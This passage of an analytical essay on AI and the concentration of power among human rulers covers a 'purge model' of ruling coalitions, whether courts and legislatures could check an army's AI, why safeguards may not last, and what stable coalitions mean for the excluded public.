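Courts, legislatures and voters that keep some power of their own can protect members of a ruling group from one another. Qureshi, summarising the interview with Hadshar, mentions her interest in giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A court that could inspect an army's AI using equally good systems would be harder to deceive than one that had to rely on the army's word.

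In the purge model, outsiders count only if they still have power after losing office, so a formal right to veto adds nothing by itself. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies could supply AI. A legislature is harder to replace, but its veto has little effect if the army's systems obey the president even when the legislature objects.

#### Who would keep the safeguards in place?

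80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Forethought accepts this but gives two reasons to build safeguards anyway. Removing some of them would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. And many leaders may be opportunists, who would take power if given the chance but would not work for years to get it.

The purge model suggests that a safeguard lasts only if the people who benefit from it are together strong enough to defend it, and no group among them would gain by giving it up. An audit that protects two weak ministers from a dominant president will probably not last, but one that protects each of three near-equals might, as long as they remain near-equals. Rapid progress in AI makes safeguards harder to maintain, because a group that can defend one this year may be too weak to do so next year.

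### The people outside

A stable coalition may keep its members safe and still be terrible for everyone else. In the purge model, outsiders receive nothing no matter who rules. A, B and C may spare one another for decades while sharing 120 million a year they take from the public.

AI could make this kind of rule last longer, because a member's death can break up a human coalition but AI systems don't have to die. Forethought warns that rulers could use them to pursue their goals far into the future. Rulers who fall out with one another may also need outside help, which gives the public a chance to ask for something in return. A remedy that only protected the rulers from one another would remove that chance.
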